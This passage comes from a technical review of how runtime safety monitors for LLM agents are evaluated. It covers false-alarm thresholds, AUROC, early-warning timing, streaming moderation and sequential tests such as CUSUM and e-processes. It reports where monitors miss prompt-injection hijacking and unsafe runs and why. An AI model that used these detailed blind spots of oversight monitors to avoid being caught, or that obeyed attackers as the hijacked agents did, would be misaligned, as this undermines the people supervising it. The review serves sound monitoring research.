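Gao decided beforehand that a monitor should detect at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. Not everyone uses that standard, but the monitors missed it for different reasons, and those differences matter for improving a monitor.

On Models Under Pressure, the threshold was probably too cautious. With only 69 good units, only the highest score among them could serve as the threshold at the 5% budget, and the actual false-alarm rate was far below the operator's limit. More calibration data might recover some of the missed cases. LASR had plenty of data, but the scores of the two groups overlap. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement at the 5% budget, the monitor using activations alone still detected only 74.8%.

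On AgentDojo, three monitors with thresholds set in advance exceeded their 10% false-alarm budget on the test cases. The last-token monitor's false-alarm rate should have been at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same mix, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The other two monitors, one reading only text and one combining text with activations, each had a false-alarm rate of 20.0%.

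ST-WebAgentBench had too few good units for the rule to set a threshold. It had 23, and the rule needs 29 for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao records this as an abstention, because a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

The AgentDojo results include only 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao had set a minimum of 40 in advance, so the paper labels the evidence insufficient. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. At the 5% budget, all the correct alarms came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from Slack tasks, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. A monitor can therefore stay within its false-alarm budget across all tasks but far exceed it for one group of users.

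Both rates also use an unusual unit, the AgentDojo case, which consists of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. The 31 cases with both kinds of attempt therefore count towards both rates. This suits a system that retries a task ten times without stopping at the first alarm, but it does not describe an agent that tries once.

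The text monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget was 35.7% with one attempt per case and a new threshold, compared with 5.3% with ten attempts, although only 14 unsafe cases remained in the one-attempt test. When Gao repeated that test with each of the ten attempts, six had too few good cases to set a 5% threshold.

### Dubey's monitor on other people's data

Dubey's monitor uses simple records, such as what the agent wrote, which tools it called and how long each step took. It is trained on healthy runs to predict the next step, and it adds up its prediction errors to give a score. Its threshold is based on the highest score from each run in a separate set of healthy runs, as in the procedure above.

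On AFTraj-2K, another research group's collection, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures at a 5% budget, about what it would have caught by flagging runs at random, even though its AUROC was 0.745. On ATBench, a second outside collection, its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but it caught 31.1% of the unsafe runs. The two AUROCs are too similar to predict this sixfold difference in the share caught.

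According to Dubey, the monitor did poorly on AFTraj-2K because it needs several steps to accumulate evidence and most of the failures there ended soon after onset. It caught 50.9% of the few that continued for at least nine steps.

Changing the agent's model hurt the monitor's performance even more. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to runs by Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of the healthy runs, and its AUROC fell to 0.527. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator who replaces the agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate the monitor.

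### What AUROC can fairly claim

AUROC lets two research groups compare their scores without first agreeing on how many false alarms to allow, and an unlucky set of calibration runs can't distort the comparison. It also uses every pair of good and bad runs, so it usually varies less than a detection rate based on a few dozen failures. It is a good starting point for a researcher who wants to know whether activations contain any sign of coming failure, or which of twenty early designs deserves more work.

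AUROC also helps to explain a low detection rate. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector had an AUROC of 0.09 on a particular attack, so it ranked nearly all the attacks below harmless prompts, and no sensible threshold could have fixed that. Another detector missed nearly all of the same attacks on the same model but had an AUROC of 0.918. Its ranking was mostly sound, and the problem was the highest-scoring harmless prompts.

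In Gao's scheme, a good AUROC on new data supports the claim that a probe can extract relevant information from the activations. Claiming that the probe adds something useful requires comparing it with a text-only monitor. The probe passed that test in two of the four settings. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised detection at the 5% budget from 37.7% to 64.2%. A claim about alarms also requires a threshold fixed in advance and the error rates measured at that threshold.

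AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. That makes results from different test sets easier to compare, but it can hide a large number of false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data in the published evaluations they examined. They then tested their own detectors on finished runs, as a reviewer would, and one had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were attacks, that detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

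Abbasi and colleagues fixed that detector's threshold in advance, but they chose it to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, which puts no limit on false alarms. Precision also varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when they changed only the share of harmless test runs that resembled attacks.

Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can lead to worse alarms. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method is not reliable, since training for a 5% budget lowered the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%. Still, an evaluator who already knows the budget should choose between monitors by their detection rate at that budget, measured on runs kept apart from the final test.

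## Scoring when the first alarm comes

Fixing the threshold in advance gives an accurate recall and false-alarm rate, but neither figure depends on when the alarm came. In the 1,000-run example, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 failing runs. Suppose that in 60 of those 90, the alarm comes after the agent has already done the harm. Recall is still 90%, but the operator had a timely warning of only 30% of the failures. Precision is still 67%, but only 30 of the 135 alarms, or 22%, gave the operator a chance to prevent harm.

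Hospitals have had the same problem. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues, in which the model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before staff had ordered a first test or treatment. The model's predictions may have partly reflected clinicians' suspicions.

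### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues designed PREWARN, short for pre-onset warning evaluation, for any failure with an annotated onset. It has three steps:

1. Calibrate. The evaluator chooses an error budget and sets the threshold on separate validation data. The budget usually limits false alarms, but it can limit missed failures instead if those cost more.
2. Run. The monitor goes through each test response token by token with that threshold, and the evaluator records every flagged token and the first alarm.
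3. Score. The evaluator compares the alarms with the onset.

The onset is known only in hindsight, but the evaluator uses it only to grade alarms that the monitor has already raised. The main measures are:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses with an alarm at any point |
| Early-warning rate | Share of those flagged responses in which the first alarm comes before the onset |
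| Lead | Median distance between the onset and the first alarm in the flagged failing responses |
| Warning coverage | Share of tokens flagged in the 256 tokens before the onset, pooled over all failing responses |

The early-warning rate and the lead leave out failures that the monitor missed. A monitor that flagged one failing run early and missed the other 99 would have an early-warning rate of 100%. In the 1,000-run example, the early-warning rate is 30/90, or 33%. Multiplying it by the 90% detection rate gives 30%, the share of all failures that the operator could have acted on.

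Warning coverage has a different weakness. A monitor can raise it by flagging more tokens everywhere, so De Negri and colleagues also report the share of tokens flagged before the 256-token window. If the two shares are similar, the monitor has not detected anything specific to the approaching failure.

The early-warning rate also depends on where the onsets are. If failures begin near the end of a response, even a randomly timed alarm will usually come before the onset. PREWARN therefore includes a chance reference called random alarms, which flags each token with the same small probability, set to use up the same false-alarm budget.

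### Repetition loops in three open models

De Negri and colleagues tried the protocol on responses that collapse into endless repetition. They gave 3,630 prompts to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and sampled ten responses to each prompt. In the main test set, between 3.2% and 8.6% of responses fell into a loop. The onset is the first token of the passage that the model later repeats, so a warning has to come before any repetition is visible.

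The table compares random alarms with "frozen" probes, which read the model's activations without changing the model. Both may raise false alarms on up to 5% of healthy responses.

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Apertus | Random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after |
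| Llama | Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama | Random alarms | 0.881 | 29% | 34% | 632 tokens after |
| Mistral | Frozen probe | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | Random alarms | 0.903 | 35% | 17% | 1,254 tokens after |

Random alarms have an AUROC close to 0.9, even though they contain no information about the text. Looping responses always run to the 4,096-token limit, so they have more tokens on which a high score can occur by chance. The earlier rule that fires only at that limit has an even higher AUROC, but it never gives a warning.

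The probes' AUROCs are almost identical, but the Apertus probe usually gives a warning and the Mistral probe usually doesn't. An operator could still use the Mistral probe to cut a loop short. Part of the difference may be that Mistral's loops begin earlier, which leaves its probe less text to work from. The limit rule's median delay implies that half of Mistral's loops begin within about the first 410 tokens, compared with 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama.

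A simple repetition counter shows why warning coverage should be reported with a second measure. The counter measures how many recent tokens had already appeared shortly before. On Apertus it flagged 23% of tokens in the warning window, more than the frozen probe's 19%, but the counter's median first alarm came 230 tokens after the onset. It also flagged 15% of tokens before the window, compared with the probe's 6%. The counter mostly flagged responses that had been repetitive from the start.

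De Negri and colleagues also trained "adapted" probes, which add small trainable parts to the model's layers and need a second pass through those layers. On Apertus, adaptation at the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% but raised the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the onset, often in responses that already had an early alarm.

AUROC was also a poor guide to which probe to choose. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes for Apertus on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and compared each ranking with the probes' warning coverage on test data. The agreement was 0.33 for the AUROC ranking and 0.94 for the warning coverage ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

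Early warnings also depend heavily on the false-alarm budget. A stricter budget means a higher threshold, which a rising score takes longer to reach. The frozen probes' early-warning rates and median first alarms were:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, 38 tokens after onset | 18%, 250 after | 8%, 300 after |
| 5% | 66%, 172 before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
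| 10% | 75%, 253 before | 72%, 368 before | 38%, 57 after |

Cutting the budget on Llama from 5% to 1% lowered the detection rate only from 100% to 97% but eliminated most of the early warnings. An evaluator who reports a lead should always give the budget with it.

At the 1% budget, the Llama probe's early-warning rate is 18%, lower than the 32% for random alarms. This comparison is unfair to the probe because the rates count only flagged loops, and random alarms flagged only 7% of loops. The probe gave early warning on about 18% of all loops, compared with about 2% for random alarms.

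The frozen probes also gave fewer early warnings on prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. With the 5% thresholds, the early-warning rate fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The false-alarm rate on these prompts was only about 0.3%, so the thresholds were in effect much stricter than intended. Both the stricter thresholds and the unfamiliar prompts could have contributed to the drop.

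These results cover only one kind of failure, and the lead depends on where the labeller puts the onset. If the onset were the first visible repeat, every alarm would come earlier relative to it. Labelling the onset too late has the same effect. In ten of 139 Apertus loops, the labelling model placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than a human reviewer did, so an alarm well inside the loop would have counted as a warning. The figures above use the reviewers' onsets.

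Response length could also explain the early warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do well partly by recognising that a response has run long. An operator could get that information from a token counter. De Negri and colleagues compare the probes with only one length-based rule, the limit rule. A rule that fires at a lower token count, calibrated to the same budget, would be a harder test.

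### Distance from the end of the run

Many collections of agent runs have outcome labels but no onsets. Huang and colleagues worked with such data, so their lead measures how much of the run was left at the first alarm. If a failed run has *T* steps and the first alarm comes at step *A*, then

lead = average of (T − A) / T over all failed runs

A missed failure counts as zero. An alarm on the final step of a failed run also counts as a miss, and an alarm on the final step of a successful run does not count as a false alarm.

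Huang and colleagues compared their monitor, PrefixGuard, with four older methods. Two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failing runs on three benchmarks, averaged over the settings tested, but their alarms came just before the runs ended. One of these two, principal component analysis (PCA), learns the usual mix of tool calls in successful runs and measures how far a new run departs from it. The table gives recall and lead for PCA and two versions of PrefixGuard, all with a nominal false-alarm budget of 10%. One version predicts failure within three steps, and the other predicts failure at any later point.

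| Benchmark | PCA | PrefixGuard, within three steps | PrefixGuard, any later point |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 41%, 0.03 | 51%, 0.04 | 66%, 0.40 |
| τ²-Bench | 100%, 0.08 | 100%, 0.17 | 88%, 0.55 |
| SkillsBench | 100%, 0.06 | 74%, 0.06 | 70%, 0.56 |
| TerminalBench | 100%, 0.04 | 96%, 0.22 | 88%, 0.62 |

Given the average length of the runs, PCA's leads on the last three benchmarks are between one and two steps, and one step is the smallest lead that counts as detection. PCA's perfect recall would therefore be of little use to an operator trying to save time. But PrefixGuard is not better in every setting, since on SkillsBench its three-step version caught fewer failures than PCA and warned no earlier.

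Huang and colleagues include missed failures when they average the lead, so a lead of 0.30 could mean that a monitor caught every failure with 30% of the run left, or that it caught 40% of failures with 75% left. Dividing by recall gives the average for the runs it caught. For the WebArena lead of 0.40, where recall was 0.66, that average is 0.40 / 0.66, or about 61% of the run. De Negri and colleagues leave out the misses, take a median and measure from the onset, so their leads aren't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' leads.

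Measuring lead from the end of the run suits a monitor meant to stop wasteful runs. If the operator stops each run at the first alarm, the lead equals the average share of a failed run that the operator skips. It does not account for successful runs that the operator stops by mistake.

Lead is a poor measure for a monitor that has to prevent harm. If an agent deletes a customer's records at step 20 of a 50-step run and the alarm comes at step 25, the lead is 0.50 because half the run remains, but the alarm is five steps too late. If the agent deletes them at step 50 and the alarm comes at step 49, the lead is only 0.02, but the operator may still be able to stop the deletion.

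A run's length can also change for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Suppose an agent gets stuck at step 10 and the alarm comes at step 15. With a limit of 30 steps the lead is 0.50, and with a limit of 100 steps it is 0.85.

An early alarm also doesn't prove that the monitor noticed anything going wrong. The predictor in the Django example, which never reads the run, could flag every attempt at the harder task at the first step. If each run lasted 20 steps, its lead would be 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, higher than any in the table. It would also have an early-warning rate of 100% in runs where the failure began after the first step. Task difficulty may contribute to PrefixGuard's long leads too, since every task in its test set also appeared in its training data. Calculating recall and lead separately for each task, and comparing them with the task's false-alarm rate, would help show how much it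 contributes.

### Timing in streaming moderation

Chatbots usually display a response as they write it, so a content filter that waits for the full text either delays the response or lets the user read harmful material first. Streaming moderators check the text as it appears. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report that their moderator reached a macro F1 score (F1 averaged over harmful and harmless responses) above 0.95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of a response.

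That percentage measures how much of the response the moderator avoided reading, but not whether the harm had begun. In Li and colleagues' data, harmful words are spread roughly evenly through harmful responses and make up about a third of the text. The typical harmful response has about 416 words, so a moderator that stopped it at 18% would let through about 75 words, about 25 of them harmful. Their moderator can also be set to wait until it has flagged a chosen number of tokens, which reduces false alarms but lets more text through.

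In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator to forecast harm. For each prefix in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and a separate safety model scored them. The average score became the moderator's training target. A harmless prefix therefore gets a high score if it usually leads to harmful text, and a low score if it usually leads to harmless text, even if the response it came from turned harmful.

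The timing test used 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence, so an alarm on its last word counted the same as one on its first. The largest version of the moderator was on time for 92.6% of the responses and late for 2.5%, and it raised no alarm for 4.9%. But in 91% of the responses the marked sentence was the first in the response, so there was little or no earlier text from which to forecast.

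The timing test contains no safe responses, so a moderator that flagged everything within a few tokens would always be on time. Precision is necessarily 100%, so the reported F1 of 97.5 gives no information beyond the recall of 95.1%. Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms on a different set of responses, where the rate was 4.5%. A fuller test would measure timing and false alarms on the same kind of traffic.

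Researchers also disagree about how to score an alarm that comes a sentence before the harm. PREWARN counts it as a warning, and Kavumba and colleagues count it as on time. De Negri and colleagues say that the developers of Qwen3Guard, a rival moderator, report such alarms separately and give no credit for them. Igor Itkin's 2026 work on detecting made-up statements treats them as misses. The same moderator could score well or badly depending on the convention.

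### Scoring a probability at every step

Some monitors give a probability at each step, such as a 70% chance that the run will succeed. An operator may want to use that number directly, for example by calling in a person when the expected cost of failure exceeds the cost of that person's time. The evaluator then has to check both whether the probabilities are accurate and when they cross a threshold.

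A common shortcut is to reduce each run's probabilities to one number, such as their average, the lowest or the last, and compare it with the outcome. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that this can reward false forecasts. In their example, a run has a 50% chance of success after step 1. Step 2 is equally likely to bring good news, which raises the chance to 70%, or bad news, which lowers it to 30%.

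The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The table gives the expected Brier score for honest forecasts and for two false ones.

| Forecasts after steps 1 and 2 | Score the average | Score the lowest | Score the last | Score every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
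| Exaggerated: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain at first: 1.0, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

If the evaluator scores the average of a monitor's forecasts, the monitor does better by exaggerating its later forecasts to offset the less informed first one. If the evaluator scores the lowest probability, the monitor does better by starting out certain of success. Scoring only the last forecast doesn't penalise honesty, but it ignores the early forecasts, which are the ones an operator could act on.

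Honesty wins only in the final column. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score, and the Brier score has this property for a single forecast. Raghu and colleagues extend it to a whole run by scoring every step against the final outcome and adding up the results:

run score = sum over steps of (weight of step *t*) × (score of the forecast at step *t*)

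If the weights are positive and fixed in advance, the monitor gets the best expected score only by reporting, at every step, the true chance of success given what has happened so far. Its forecasts may rise and fall during the run as the agent makes mistakes or recovers from them.

Their default weights do not quite meet that condition, because they favor early steps by an amount that depends on the run's final length, which is known only in hindsight. The first step has a weight of 0.67 in a two-step run and 0.18 in a ten-step run. Suppose that half of all runs succeed at step 2, the other half fail at step 10, and nothing distinguishes them at step 1. The true chance of success is 50%, but the first forecast that gets the best weighted Brier score is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.18), or about 79%. Raghu and colleagues note that their proof applies separately to runs of each length, but a live monitor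 must make its forecasts before the length is known. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid the problem, although longer runs then count for more.

Proper scores can reveal errors that AUROC misses. Raghu and colleagues asked an agent for its confidence throughout 201 customer-service runs, and most of its answers were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They then rescaled these answers to fit the actual success rate. AUROC changed by only 0.01, because the order of the runs had barely changed. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, improved by 5.67. This is equivalent to multiplying the typical probability given to the true outcome by about 290. But the rescaled forecasts were only 0.008 better than giving every run the average success rate, so the agent's confidence contained almost no useful information.

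An operator does not need accurate probabilities if they only compare scores with a threshold set from a false-alarm budget. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would change the threshold but not the alarms. A proper scoring rule doesn't measure timing, so a monitor whose probabilities trigger alarms still needs a test of when those alarms come.

Runs that never reach an outcome are harder to score. In Raghu and colleagues' tests on WebShop, 145 of the 308 runs they analysed hit the step limit before finishing, and these lasted about three times as long as the finished ones. Leaving them out would have removed many of the harder cases. Counting them as failures improved the average log score from −0.816 to −0.657, but only because the forecasts for those runs were already fairly low. The paper also gives an exact method, which requires an estimate of each unfinished run's chance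 of success and assumes that the reason for stopping gives no further information about the outcome. That assumption may be reasonable for a fixed step limit, but the method does not cover runs that the monitor itself stopped because they looked likely to fail.

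## Alarm rules from sequential testing

To warn early, a monitor has to check a run after every step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. An operator can limit that risk by setting the threshold from the highest score in each of many complete good runs. Another way is to use rules from sequential testing, which dates from the 1940s. These rules combine the evidence from all the steps so far, and some limit the chance of a false alarm however long the run lasts.

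### Why repeated checking inflates false alarms

Suppose a checker flags or clears each step of a run. It flags 60% of the steps in failing runs and 20% of those in good runs, and the steps are independent. An ordinary significance test counts the flags so far and raises an alarm if at most 5% of good runs would have at least that many. If the operator applies the test once, at a step chosen beforehand, its false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

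If the operator applies the test after each of ten steps, the false alarm rate is 8.1%. Two flags in the first two steps trigger an alarm in 4% of good runs. Another 1.3% do not trigger an alarm then but reach three flags by step 4, and later checks add more. In the 1,000-run example, this would mean 73 false alarms among the 900 good runs, although no single check exceeds the 5% limit. The rate keeps rising with the length of the run. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm.

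Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms from repeated testing of a language model that judges the output of an AI product. A common way to check such a judge is to compare its recent scores with human ones, rerunning a 5% significance test whenever a new score arrives. On streams where nothing changed, this test raised a false alarm 75% of the time. In another experiment, where the judge changed partway through, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

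Dividing the 5% among the checks prevents this build-up but makes real problems harder to detect. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found both effects in daily checks on machine-learning systems.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test designed for repeated checking. After each step it compares how well two explanations account for what the monitor has seen:

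evidence = Pr(flags and clears so far | failing run) / Pr(flags and clears so far | good run)

The evidence starts at 1. A flag multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a clear step multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

The test has an upper and a lower boundary, which depend on the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β that the operator will accept:

- If the evidence reaches (1 − β) / α, the test declares the run a failure.
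- If the evidence falls to β / (1 − α), the test declares the run good.
- Between the boundaries, it waits for another step.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 18 and about 0.105. Three flags in a row raise the evidence to 27, and four clear steps in a row lower it to 0.0625, so either sequence ends the test. The formulas are approximate because the evidence usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

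The lower boundary suits a factory inspector who wants to accept a good batch and move on. It is risky for an agent monitor, because a run that shows no sign of trouble in its first four steps can still go wrong at the fifth. A monitor that has to watch the whole run can drop the lower boundary and keep only the upper one.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Without the lower boundary, the monitor needs a limit on the chance that the evidence ever gets too high in a good run. An e-process provides one. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, is never negative, and is not expected to rise from one step to the next in a good run, given everything seen so far. The checker's evidence qualifies because its expected factor on a good run is

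0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then gives the limit:

Pr(evidence ever reaches 1/α | good run) ≤ α

The reason is the same as in a fair betting game, where many gamblers each start with one dollar and no bet has a positive expected profit. If more than 5% of them could reach 20 dollars, those gamblers could stop there and the average holding would be more than one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. Likewise, at most 5% of good runs can ever reach an evidence value of 20.

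With α at 5%, the monitor therefore raises an alarm at 20:

| Steps so far | Evidence | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, flag | 9 | No |
| Flag, flag, flag | 27 | Yes |
| Flag, flag, clear | 4.5 | No |
| Flag, flag, clear, flag | 13.5 | No |
| Flag, flag, clear, flag, flag | 40.5 | Yes |

Over ten steps, this rule raises alarms in 2.6% of good runs and 72% of failing ones, or about 23 false alarms and 72 correct ones in the 1,000-run example. The false-alarm rate is well below 5% because the threshold of 20 has to cover runs of any length. An operator who knows that every run lasts ten steps can lower the threshold to 13.5, which catches 77% of failing runs and raises false alarms in 4.2% of good ones.

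Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average time such a test takes to detect a real failure is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth in log evidence per step. In a failing run, the checker's log evidence grows by an average of 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = 0.38 per step, so an alarm takes about ln 20 / 0.38 = 8 steps. On AFTraj-2K, where most failures end within three steps of their onset, a checker this weak would usually raise the alarm too late.

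Software companies face a similar problem when they release an update to a small share of devices and watch for faults. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, argues that e-processes suit these trials better than older sequential methods, which allow only a few checks planned in advance. With e-processes, a trial can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so fewer users are affected.

### When a good run turns bad

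The checker example assumes that a failing run differs from a good one from the first step onward. But many agents start well and go wrong later, and their early clear steps then count against a later alarm. Five clear steps reduce the evidence to 0.5^5 ≈ 0.03, so if the run then turns bad, the monitor needs six flags in a row to reach 20, instead of three.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 to deal with this. It stops the evidence from falling below its starting value:

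new evidence = the larger of 1 and (old evidence × factor for this step)

Statisticians usually write this rule with logarithms, so they add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors, and the lower limit is 0. With this limit, three flags in a row raise the alarm, however many clear steps came before them.

CUSUM also raises more false alarms, because evidence that a run is good does not accumulate. With the threshold still at 20, it raises an alarm in 7.2% of good ten-step runs, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. On an endless stream, a false alarm is certain eventually. Operators of change detectors therefore set a minimum for the average time to a false alarm (the average run length), then look for the rule with the smallest expected delay (the average time from the change to the alarm).

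The average time to a false alarm can make a monitor seem safer than it is. The checker's average is about 100 steps, yet about 38% of good 50-step runs would have a false alarm. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns against treating this average as a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An operator who has a limit on false alarms per run has to calculate or measure the rate per run.

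Dubey's monitor combines CUSUM with a limit per run. It keeps a running total of prediction errors, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step, and never lets the total fall below 0, but its threshold comes from complete healthy runs. On 1,002 runs with planted faults, Dubey compared it with a method that judges each step separately. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, and 40 points higher when at least nine did.

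### How fast a monitor can detect a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied change detection to hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes up. The paper tested this on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection with human labels for each token. Of these responses, 943 contained at least one hallucination, and hallucinations lasted about 11 tokens on average.

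A theorem by Gary Lorden sets a lower limit on the delay of any detector. It is accurate when false alarms are rare:

minimum delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / (average evidence per token after the onset)

The evidence per token is the average logarithm of the probability ratio in Wald's test. Itkin estimated it at 3.5 from 33 measurements of each token, including the model's token probabilities. If one false alarm per 100 tokens is allowed on average, the minimum delay is ln 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

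Actual detectors were much slower at the same false-alarm setting. The "learned CUSUM" in the table gets its scores from a small neural network that reads the tokens in order.

| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

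The delays exclude missed onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Recall may also be low because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. The false-alarm setting is loose enough that, if false alarms occurred independently, about 70% of clean responses of about 120 tokens would have at least one. The learned CUSUM's recall rose from 19% to 32% as the average time to a false alarm increased from 50 to 200 tokens. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall, so this rise suggests that premature alarms had caused many of the misses.

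Most of the learned CUSUM's speed came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the nonlinear scores saved another 4.5. Giving the network access to earlier tokens saved 1.9 more, which could be due to chance. Itkin calculated that the trained score used less than a quarter of the evidence available in the measurements. The 1.3-token limit is probably too optimistic because it treats neighbouring tokens as independent, so it is only a rough guide to how much improvement is possible.

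### Turning a verifier's scores into evidence

For the invented checker, the flag rates are known exactly. A real monitor usually produces scores of unknown reliability. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR listed in 2026, describe a way to turn such scores into sequential evidence. They start with a verifier, which is any model that scores an agent's progress after each step, and a set of finished runs with outcome labels. For each step number, they train a simple classifier to estimate the chance of failure from all the scores so far. They then calculate

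evidence = (chance of failure / chance of success) × (share of successful runs / share of failing runs)

By Bayes' rule, this equals the ratio in Wald's test if the classifier is accurate. If 30% of past runs failed and the classifier puts the chance of failure at 75%, the evidence is 3 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 7. With α at 5%, the alarm would not sound until the estimated chance of failure reached about 90%. If only 10% of past runs had failed, 69% would be enough, because the same estimate would then be further above the past failure rate.

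E-valuator offers two thresholds for keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level α. The first is 1/α, from Ville's inequality, which is valid for runs of any length if the estimated ratios are correct. The second is set from the highest evidence reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, and it limits the false-alarm rate with a stated confidence. This guarantee holds even if the ratios are inaccurate, as long as future runs resemble the calibration runs, but a poor classifier makes the monitor miss more failures.

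They tested both versions on mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), question answering (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro) and online chess games. For comparison, they raised an alarm whenever the verifier's estimated chance of success fell below α. They tried this with the raw estimates and with estimates recalibrated to match actual success rates. On HotpotQA, with an unusually loose budget of 50%, the results were:

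| Alarm rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier score | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, 1/α threshold | 21% | 62% |

The recalibrated score caught slightly more failures only by exceeding the budget. The raw score also exceeded its budget on HotpotQA when the budget was above 40%, but stayed within it on MedQA and MATH. With the calibrated threshold, E-valuator had the highest detection rate of the methods that stayed within budget.

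Recalibration can make the predicted chance of success accurate without limiting the false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. An alarm on every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the successful runs.

The 1/α threshold was most conservative on short runs, as in the ten-step example. At the same 50% budget, its false-alarm rate was only 4.5% on MedQA, where runs averaged 2.4 steps. Sadhuka and colleagues generally recommend the calibrated threshold and suggest 1/α for agents that may run indefinitely.

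E-valuator also tests what happens if the operator stops each run at its alarm. On MATH, this used 81% of the original tokens and solved 50% of the problems, compared with 58% when every run finished, so it kept 86% of the original accuracy. Stopping runs by the raw or recalibrated scores used more than 95% of the tokens to keep as much accuracy.

The saving is modest. Stopping a run reduces accuracy only if the run would have succeeded, so E-valuator must have stopped about 14% of the successful runs. An operator without a monitor could skip 19% of the problems at random, save about as many tokens, and keep 81% of the accuracy, which is about five percentage points less than with E-valuator. Alarms based on the raw and recalibrated scores did worse than random skipping, probably because they stopped runs after the agent had already used most of the tokens.

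### A single threshold with conformal risk control

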